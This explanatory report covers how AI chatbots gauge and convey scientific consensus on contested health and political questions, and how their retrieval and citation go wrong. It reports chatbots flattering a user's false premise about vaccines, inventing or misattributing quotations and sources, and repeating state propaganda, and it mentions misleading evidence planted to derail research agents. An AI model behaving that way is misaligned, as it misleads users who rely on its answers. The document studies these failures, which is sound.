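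In the 1870s, the Harvard physician Edward Clarke argued that hard study damaged young women's reproductive health, and many doctors, nearly all of them men, found this plausible. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women in the profession, surveyed women about their health and found little reason for most of them to rest during menstruation. A more diverse profession, with more women in it, would probably have tested Clarke's claim sooner, though Jacobi's sex didn't make her survey right.

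### Ways of measuring consensus

Researchers have several ways of measuring agreement, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Method | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding papers | Positions in published research | Views that researchers hold but don't write down; papers that reuse the same data |
| Surveying scientists | Opinions of those who reply | People who don't reply; differences in how well respondents know the subject |
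| Expert panel | Opinions of a fixed group, often with their confidence | Experts outside the group |
| Assessment report | The joint judgement of authors who reviewed the literature | Disagreements that the authors settled in private; newer research |
| Graded evidence | The quality of the studies behind a claim | Whether experts agree |

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, is the best-known count of papers. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and judged whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. They found that 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The widely quoted figure of 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Critics objected that only a third of all the abstracts had endorsed the view. Cook and colleagues answered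 that scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, just as astronomers don't state that the Earth orbits the Sun.

They also tested this by asking the scientists to rate their own papers in full, and received ratings for 2,142. The volunteers had found no position in 62.5% of those abstracts, but the scientists reported no position in only 35.5% of the papers. Rejections also rose, from 12 to 39, and 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus. Many papers had therefore seemed to take no position only because the volunteers read just the abstracts. The ratings don't show that every paper without a stated position agreed, and many of the endorsements did not specify that humans cause most of the warming.

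In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry counted every paper without a position as accepting the consensus. They found four sceptical papers in a sample of 2,718 published from 2012 onwards, and reported a consensus of 99.85%. Leaving out the papers without a position gives about 99.5%, so the choice hardly matters for climate change. It could matter greatly on a new question, where researchers may take no position because they don't know the answer.

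A survey avoids the problem of silence by asking experts directly. In 2023, Peter Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024) describes the method. The survey took about ten seconds to answer, and 6,807 people replied. The network of institutions can repeat it with little effort as opinion changes. But two-thirds of the scientists did not reply, and a geologist's answer is weaker evidence about a virus than a virologist's.

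The University of Chicago's business school runs a standing panel of economists, who can answer "uncertain" and state their confidence. In 2013 it asked them whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed and about a quarter were uncertain. But when asked whether the increase would be desirable policy, nearly half agreed and about one in nine disagreed. A chatbot that reported only the second result, which also involves value judgements, would hide the disagreement about jobs.

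In assessment reports, experts review a whole literature together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. The drawback is that a full cycle of reports takes years.

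Medicine mostly uses GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and can raise it for a very large effect. GRADE does not measure whether experts agree, since doctors can all agree that the evidence for a treatment is poor. It rates the strength of a recommendation separately, and that strength depends partly on what patients value.

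### Two claims compared

The claim that vaccines cause autism became prominent in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet*. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found no more autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine than among those who hadn't. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled studies covering more than 1.2 million children and also found no link. Autism diagnoses kept rising in Japan after it stopped using the MMR vaccine in 1993, and in the United States after manufacturers removed the mercury-based preservative thimerosal from routine childhood vaccines.

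This meets Miller's conditions well. The researchers used common diagnostic and statistical standards, relied on different kinds of evidence, and worked in countries with different health systems and vaccine schedules. In December 2025, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the more recent studies and again found no causal link.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes two sample replies to a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and wants to know the mechanism. One refers to "various theories" and a scientific picture that is "complex and still debated". The paper classes this as sycophancy because the reply goes along with the user's premise without stating the consensus. The better reply says the consensus strongly rejects a link and offers to discuss why the claim fails. Its conclusion is right, but its details still need checking,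 because it says the original study "was retracted for fraud", which merges two events. *The Lancet* retracted the study in 2010 because it misdescribed how the children were selected and whether an ethics committee had approved the work, and the *BMJ* called it fraudulent a year later.

The results are very different for the claim that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came from a laboratory. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and researchers found genetic traces of susceptible species there. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Wuhan also has a major laboratory that studied related coronaviruses, though no public evidence shows that it had this virus before the outbreak. Each side has a plausible explanation for the evidence it lacks, since the market's animals were removed early on and China has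 not released all the laboratory's records.

Expert opinion favours an animal origin for COVID-19, but the question is not settled. In a survey that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave natural spread from animals an average probability of 77%, and a research accident 21%. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not investigate or rule out a laboratory leak because China had withheld information. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025.

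Counting papers would overstate the agreement here, because many papers on the virus's origin reanalyse the same early cases and market samples. In Goldman's terms, they are only partly independent. A chatbot should say that most specialists consider an animal origin more likely, explain what evidence is missing, and say that a laboratory origin remains possible. Companies have been too certain before. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped that May.

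The average of 77% also does not show how much the experts disagree. If every expert gave a probability of 77%, they would agree completely that an animal origin is likely but unproven, but the average would be the same if 77% of them were certain of it and the rest were certain of a leak. The actual answers were spread out, and about one expert in five thought some other origin was at least as likely as a natural one.

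### When authorities contradict each other

A simpler policy would be to accept what the leading public health agency says, but on November 19, 2025, that policy would have changed a chatbot's answer about vaccines overnight. Until then, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On the revised page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC argues that existing research can't exclude a link, so denying one is "not an evidence-based claim". The old sentence, "Vaccines do not cause autism", is still on the page as a heading with an asterisk, and a footnote explains that it remains because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

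The CDC offered no new study that found that vaccines cause autism. Its main argument is that a connection remains possible, but Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation pointed out in *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) that no study can rule out every possible connection. The CDC also objects that the MMR studies are retrospective and observational and so "cannot prove causation", but the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in people is also observational.

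The page correctly reports a difference in the evidence: official reviews found high-strength evidence of no association for MMR, but inadequate evidence "to accept or reject" one for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Reviewers use that phrase when they have too few good studies of a particular vaccine and outcome. It doesn't mean a connection is likely. Researchers have also studied ingredients that several vaccines share. A Danish study published in 2025 covered about 1.2 million children and 50 health conditions and found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines. The CDC picks out one supplementary result, a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in some birth years. With 50 conditions and the usual 5% threshold, two or three results would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance, in either direction, even if aluminium had no effect. Dividing the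 children by birth year creates more opportunities for such chance results.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, from CBS News, quotes CDC officials as saying that political appointees made the change without input from the relevant staff. Other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still stated that vaccines are not linked to autism, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage*. An agency's statement usually deserves weight because its specialists have examined the evidence, and here there was little sign that they had. The health department also promised new research, but *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the department had yet to produce evidence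 of a link.

In an informal test at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2026, ChatGPT seems to have distinguished between the CDC's claims. It cited the agency's recommendation of two doses of the measles vaccine but answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). A chatbot should treat a source this way when it is reliable on one point and not on another. A general verdict on the agency is less useful. *@GrokSet* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks xAI's chatbot Grok whether the CDC is a reliable source. Grok replies that the agency has a strong record but is "not flawless", which doesn't help the user decide which of its claims to believe.

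*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) examines how much authority alone can change a model's answers. It presented four models with claims that conflicted with their earlier answers, including one that childhood vaccines directly cause autism, and varied the authority and evidence attached to each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, hardly changed its answers on the group of topics that includes vaccines, shifting mildly only when a claim had both high authority and strong evidence. Meta's Llama was more susceptible to anti-establishment framing on topics widely debated online. Some change is desirable, because a model that ignored strong new evidence could never correct itself. The CDC page is a harder test because it has the authority but lacks the evidence.

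Some chatbots have less freedom to make this distinction. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, which promises "simple answers only from official government sources". For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), the physician Gounder asked it 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers. Official bodies now contradict one another, so Google's rule against contradicting established medical consensus would give little guidance if it meant the consensus of those bodies.

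### When countries disagree

Medical authorities also disagree about youth gender medicine, but much of their disagreement is based on careful reviews. Some teenagers whose gender identity differs from their sex take puberty blockers, which pause puberty, or hormones. Finland and Sweden restricted these treatments after reviewing the evidence. In England, the Cass Review of 2024 relied on systematic reviews from the University of York, which rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers as high quality. England has since stopped prescribing them for this purpose outside research. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society, an international body of hormone specialists, have supported access to treatment, as did German-language medical societies in a 2025 guideline.

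The two sides disagree less about the evidence than this suggests, and more about how much uncertainty to accept and for whom. The Endocrine Society's own 2017 guideline rated the evidence for suppressing puberty as low quality and still advised it for suitable patients. Supporters say that doctors treat many childhood conditions on evidence of similar quality, and that withholding treatment also has effects because puberty is hard to reverse. Opponents answer that doctors should have better evidence before giving young people treatments with lasting effects, and that some patients' distress might ease without them.

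A chatbot should therefore give a consensus answer about the evidence, which is that systematic reviews have mostly found the evidence on benefits and harms to be of low certainty. It should then present the conflicting recommendations as several views, with their reasons and countries. If it followed only the user's national authority, teenagers in London and Berlin would get opposite answers, and each would be told that medicine had settled the question. Counting how many national bodies take each position wouldn't help much either, because they differ in how they reviewed the evidence and some copy one another.

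### When the consensus moves

On March 28, 2020, the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus spread mainly via surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. But earlier that month, one sick singer had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington state, and up to 52 of the other 60 people there had fallen ill. Droplets and surfaces alone could hardly explain so many cases. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO acknowledged spread through the air more clearly in 2021 and used the word "airborne" on its main information page that December.

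The early position would have largely failed to meet Miller's conditions. Specialists in hospital infection control used "airborne" for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, while physicists who study aerosols used it for anything that people inhale from the air, even at close range. The WHO's advisers came mostly from medicine, and few were experts on aerosols. Direct evidence was scarce, and the WHO treated the lack of proof of airborne spread as proof that it didn't happen. The accurate answer in March 2020 was that nobody yet knew how much the virus spread through the air.

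This case also shows that the answer can depend on which field's experts are asked. Physicians know how infections behave in hospitals, while physicists know how long particles float. A model should break the question up and match each part to the field that studies it, as with the minimum wage. Where fields overlap, it should check whether they agree before it calls anything a consensus. The question of where COVID-19 came from requires virologists and epidemiologists, but also people who investigate laboratory accidents. Virologists have the most relevant knowledge, but they also have an interest in the outcome, because a leak would damage their field. Goldman warns that a bias across a whole discipline is especially hard for a novice to detect, since the other experts the novice would consult share it.

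But a field does not automatically deserve a hearing. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because creationists depend more on a few opinion leaders. The aerosol scientists, by contrast, could point to published experiments and to outbreaks that the droplet theory explained badly.

### Manufactured doubt and manufactured agreement

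Some groups try to make a settled question look open. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry paid for research to keep the harm of smoking in dispute. One technique is to change the claim whenever a study refutes it. In Gounder's *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience*, the autism epidemiologist Craig Newschaffer describes how suspicion has moved from the MMR vaccine to thimerosal, then aluminium, then the total number of doses. Each new version takes years to test, so there is always one that nobody has ruled out yet. Gounder also criticises treating tiny, unreliable studies as equal to large, well-designed ones.

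Social media can produce a similar impression without anyone planning it. In *Here's Your Evidence*, Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues (2024) compared about 25,000 COVID-19 preprints (papers released before peer review) with 1.24 million tweets that mentioned them. They classified a sample of the preprints as supporting or opposing official guidance on matters such as vaccines and masks, and measured scientific consensus as one side's share of the papers that took a side. Views against the consensus had a share of the tweets 2 to 10 times as large as their share of the papers.

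Like Cook and colleagues, they left out papers that took no position. Official guidance is also an imperfect stand-in for what scientists think, as the dispute over airborne spread showed. However, their results were similar when they used only the papers that later passed peer review. A model that learned from the tweets would overestimate the dissent. The public can be misled in the same way. In April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, and many were unsure what to believe, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025).

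Experts can also hide their disagreements. Miller cites the historian John Beatty's account of a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses but published a joint statement that concealed this. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

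Some critics see the same thing in early statements about the origin of COVID-19. In a letter published in *The Lancet* in February 2020, 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, led a group that had funded work at the Wuhan laboratory. The journal published fuller details of his interests in 2021. In March 2020, a widely cited paper in *Nature Medicine* dismissed every laboratory scenario as implausible, but private messages later showed that some of its authors had taken the idea seriously a few weeks before. They replied that new evidence had changed their minds, which is possible. An animal origin remains the more common expert view, but readers in 2020 saw more certainty than the evidence justified.

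The best protection against manufactured doubt and manufactured agreement is to look for the evidence that would have changed the experts' minds. Critics who manufacture doubt usually demand more proof without saying what would satisfy them. People who manufacture agreement often issue a joint statement before anyone has done the studies that could support it. Neither sign is conclusive, and real dissenters can also be stubborn and badly funded. A model should avoid guessing at motives when it can describe what researchers tested and found.

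### A scale from "established" to "open"

Evidence varies in strength for questions that are neither fully settled nor fully open. The scale below treats evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does, and accounts for the quality of the studies, as GRADE does.

| Grade | Evidence it requires | Suitable wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Several independent lines of evidence; reviews in several countries agree; critics have no comparable evidence | "X does not cause Y" | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism |
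| Well supported | Good studies point one way, but they are few or leave some cases untested | "The best evidence indicates" | Aluminium in vaccines does not cause autism |
| Leaning | Most relevant experts favour one answer; an informed minority disagrees or important evidence is missing | "Most experts think X, but" | COVID-19 came from animals |
| Divided | Informed experts reach conflicting conclusions from much the same evidence | "Experts disagree, mainly because" | A $9 minimum wage would have cost jobs in 2013 |
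| Open | Too little evidence for the relevant experts to favour an answer | "Nobody knows yet" | The share of COVID-19 spread that was airborne, as of March 2020 |

A consensus answer suits the first two grades, and a multi-perspective answer suits the last two. The middle grade calls for an answer that gives each view due weight and includes the minority's reasons. Each grade applies to a specific claim, so an answer that makes several claims may need several grades. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism should get a plain "no", followed by an explanation that the evidence is most direct for MMR. Using only the weaker wording that suits less-studied vaccines would create needless doubt about MMR, which has the most studies.

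The boundaries between grades are matters of judgement, and a company should publish examples near them. It should also record the date of each grade and what would change it. A new study that finds an effect, or a large review that reaches a different conclusion, is a reason to reconsider the grade. A new agency statement is a reason to check the evidence behind it, but not to change the grade by itself. When experts from two relevant fields disagree, the claim shouldn't rank above "leaning" until someone has explained the disagreement.

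Current chatbots may not vary their wording enough to use such a scale. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 study in which researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots. Many of the questions were designed to push the models towards misinformation. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they answered with consistent confidence and few caveats, although half of the answers were problematic. The models are now old, but a reviewer can easily test newer ones by asking about claims from all five grades, removing the names of the subjects from the answers, and checking whether another person can still tell the established claims from the open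 ones.

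## Finding sources and tying the answer to them

A chatbot that grades claims by their evidence depends on retrieval to find evidence about anything recent. The software turns the question into searches, ranks the pages it finds and selects passages from them. The model then writes an answer and cites its sources. Early errors tend to persist, because the model can't use a page that the search never found.

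### From question to citation

The first step includes deciding whether to answer at all. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 to study AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, and less often for politically sensitive topics. Google says it holds Overviews back on sensitive subjects but does not publish its criteria, so outsiders can only learn whether it treats each side's subjects alike by testing it.

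A search can also reflect the user's assumptions. Someone who asks why aspartame is dangerous is likely to get pages that say it is. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked for pages on both sides of such questions by searching once for the claim and once for its opposite. Many of the same pages came up both times, so even searching both ways doesn't guarantee a varied selection.

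The language of the question can change the sources altogether. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false pro-China claims for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. In English, Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said they had, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, repeated the claims more often in English. But each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language to ordinary prompts, so one answer changes its score by five percentage points.

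Next, the software ranks the pages. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in Overviews were more credible, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results. An earlier study had found the opposite, using a coarser measure of credibility. Of the cited websites, 29.8% did not appear on that first page, so Google must select them in some other way that it hasn't explained. The choice also depends on which pages are available. NewsGuard points out that many good publishers withhold their articles from AI companies that won't pay, while propaganda sites offer theirs for free.

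Most pages are too long to use whole, so the software selects passages. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. The software cuts each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A small model converts the question and each window into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software keeps the window whose numbers best match the question's. A window can match well but leave out a qualification two paragraphs later. The short snippets in search results leave out even more. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

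The model then writes the answer, combining the passages with what it learned in training. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises an early study of this step. The four AI search engines studied did fairly well when they could copy from one page but struggled to combine information from several. Their most fluent and useful-looking statements were the least likely to be supported by the sources.

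The last step is citation. Some systems have the model cite sources as it writes, and others search for a matching page after the text is finished. The second method can link to a page that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim.

One answer can go wrong at several of these steps, as in an example from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. In June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France's reporting. Gemini wrongly relied on a satirical radio segment, presented its jokes as news, and added words to a quotation. The link it gave for the segment led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that did not contain any of this material.

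### Support, reliability and truth

A citation can reassure a reader that the source supports the statement, that the source is reliable, and that the statement is true, but none of these guarantees the others. The first two examples in the table come from audits, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Answer | Source supports it | Source is generally reliable | Statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
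| Mistral's assistant cites Xinhua for the Taiwanese petition | Yes | No | No |
| Meta AI attributes a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it | No | Yes | No |
| In March 2020, a chatbot cites the WHO for the claim that COVID-19 is not airborne | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot gives the correct election date but links to another state's election office | No | Yes | Yes |

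Xu and colleagues measured the first property by splitting the Overviews into 98,020 claims and checking each against the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all the claims, and the text the researchers could collect from those pages did not address another 7.0%. Some of the unaddressed claims may be true, or may have had support in a part of the page the software failed to read.

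They also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them. A company therefore can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing better websites. NewsGuard sells a chatbot that uses only sources it rates as generally reliable, and promises that no Russian or Chinese hoaxes will appear in its answers. The restriction should help with planted stories, but the model can still misreport an article from a good newspaper.

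Developers often test the first property separately. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) has four parts. The Grounding test checks whether a model's answer stays within a text it is given. The Parametric test consists of trivia questions that the model answers without web access, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. In the Search test, every model uses the same search tool to answer questions that require several searches, such as the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. The Multimodal test consists of questions about images. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four tests.

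When Google DeepMind launched the suite in December 2025, its own Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 68.8%, and none of the 15 models reached 70%. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are a year old, and they cover only part of what a sensitive question requires. A model that faithfully summarises a false document does well on Grounding. The trivia and search questions have single, undisputed answers, so they don't test how a model handles disagreement between good sources. And because every model uses the same search tool, the scores don't reflect any slant in the search system a company's customers use.

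### Counting supported sentences and useful citations

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the minimum wage with 12 factual sentences and 15 citations. Two sentences have no citation, five have one and five have two. A reviewer opens every link and finds that four of the five sentences with one citation are supported by it. Of the five sentences with two citations, three are supported by both, one is fully supported by only one of them, and one is supported by neither.

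Eight sentences are supported (4 + 3 + 1), so recall is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Eleven citations are useful (4 + 6 + 1), so precision is 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. If the reviewer had ignored the two sentences without citations, recall would have risen to 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, even though the answer was the same.

The chatbot could also raise its scores by cutting the four unsupported sentences. That would leave eight sentences and 12 citations, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 92%. The cuts would improve the answer if the four sentences were made up. But if one of them was the only mention of cuts in working hours, the answer would inform the reader less despite its higher scores. Neither recall nor precision would change if half the useful citations led to a lobby group's website.

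In the 2023 study, four search engines answered 1,450 queries with an average citation recall of about 50% and precision of about 75%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found similar problems in medical Overviews. It examined 24,060 statements from 3,474 Overviews. About a fifth were factual statements without a citation. Another half had citations that the researchers could check, and the cited text supported an estimated 56.7% of these, plus or minus about 12 points. If the uncited factual statements count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, the supported share falls to about 40%.

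This looks far worse than the 11% of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in the same product. But the medical study covered only health, and the researchers had to correct for a checking program that was stricter than human coders. The two studies also divided the text differently. A company that reports a single "grounding rate" should therefore say how it counted uncited sentences and who judged the rest.

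### What models do when sources conflict

One retrieved page can support a claim that another contradicts. To study how models choose between conflicting pages, Wan and colleagues gave a model one passage that answered yes to a question and one that answered no, and told it to use only those passages. They calculated each passage's *win rate*, the share of its pairings with opposing passages in which the model gave that passage's answer.

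The models responded mainly to how closely a passage matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find convincing, made little difference to a passage's win rate or even lowered it. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models tested were from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the result suggests how a publisher could gain influence without better evidence.

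More recent models do respond to the source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, so that the models could not rely on training. The study compared the probability of each answer with and without named sources. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 65% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The models mostly favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

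This order would work well for a voter registration deadline and badly for the CDC's revised page on autism. Repeating a less credible source's claim could also reverse the order, even though copies add no independent evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with further training and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preferences. When the models had the option of replying that the question couldn't be answered, most still usually picked a side.

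Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources conflict. Their benchmark has 458 search queries with an average of nine results each. Two trained annotators independently classified the conflict in each set of results, and a third reviewed their decision. The table shows how often the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, responded appropriately.

| Type of conflict | Example | Expected answer | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model knows the correct type |
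|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | A direct answer | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | The different answers combined, without a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
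| Outdated or false information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | The current, correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

The low figure is for contested questions. With an ordinary prompt, the model often gave a single viewpoint, or gave several but strongly favoured one. A citation check would have missed this problem, because the search results supported about 96% of the model's factual sentences. Asking the model to identify the type of conflict before answering doubled its success on contested questions, but reduced its success where the sources agreed by about six questions out of 161. The usual error there was hedging, so the company would get less false certainty but slightly more false balance.

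Identifying the type is hard in itself. The best model in 2025 was right 65.3% of the time. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, which fell to 66.7% when it was allowed more reasoning. Progress on this task has been modest, although models improved greatly at many others over the same period. This may be partly because the boundaries between the categories are unclear. For example, whether two findings about fasting are compatible depends on which patients each one covers.

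Only five of the benchmark's 458 queries involve false sources. *DRNOISE* (2026) focuses on this problem by adding misleading evidence to the material used by research agents, which are models that search and read in many steps. Four models that did well on clean material lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary search would rarely be this difficult, because the evidence was designed to mislead, but someone who wanted to deceive a chatbot could design such evidence too.

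In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect answers that ignore conflicts between documents. Many existing measures count a claim as supported if any document supports it. ConflictScore compares each claim with every document separately and produces two scores. The first is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. For the second, each claim's contradicting documents are divided by the total that support or contradict it, and the results are averaged over the claims. Lower is better for both scores. In one example, an older measure gave an answer a perfect score because each of its six claims had a supporting document, although four of them also had a contradicting one.

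The measure is useful for open questions but risky for settled ones. Suppose a chatbot answers that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. Nine retrieved pages agree, but the CDC's revised page contradicts it. The claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. A hedged answer could score better, because Liu and colleagues count a page as support even if it backs only part of a claim. Training a model to minimise this score on every question would push it towards false balance. The measure should apply only after someone has judged how far the relevant experts agree.

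### Audits of chatbots in use

Unlike benchmarks, which supply the documents, audits test the whole product, including its search system. In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists, working in 14 languages, rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

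Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in 24% or less. The assistants did best on questions with a simple answer. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 38% of those about whether climate change is getting better, and 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

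The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have produced more sourcing errors than users normally see. They also have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Still, they judged the answers against published criteria. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. All of these products have changed since then.

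NewsGuard's audits use harder questions. Its analysts choose false claims that are already spreading and ask chatbots about them neutrally, then as if the claims were true, and then as someone trying to create misinformation would. The results show how chatbots handle questions about known falsehoods, which are a small part of what people ask. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to subscribers, so it has a commercial reason to find that chatbots choose poor sources.

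According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers all corrected the claim, corrections rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Chatbots had become more likely both to correct a false claim and to repeat it, because they had stopped declining to answer.

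NewsGuard has also used different definitions of failure. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) counted both false answers (94 of 330) and non-responses (38) as failures and reported a fail rate of 40%, although only 28% of the answers contained false information. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports an August 2026 NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots "failed to debunk" pro-China claims 53% of the time. An answer can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it, so this figure isn't comparable with the 33% of answers that repeated false claims in Mandarin.

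Such numbers are easier to interpret alongside those for ordinary search. In the foreign propaganda test that Michigan Public reported, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines the same 30 questions (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Chatbots failed to challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines offered only false information on the first page in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the false stories they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers classed as failures still contained useful context.

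Even when the information is true, a source's name may not tell the reader enough. On September 25, 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* an audit of websites that look like local newspapers but have political backers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises the audit. Seven chatbots each gave 24 answers to election prompts involving 12 of these sites, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

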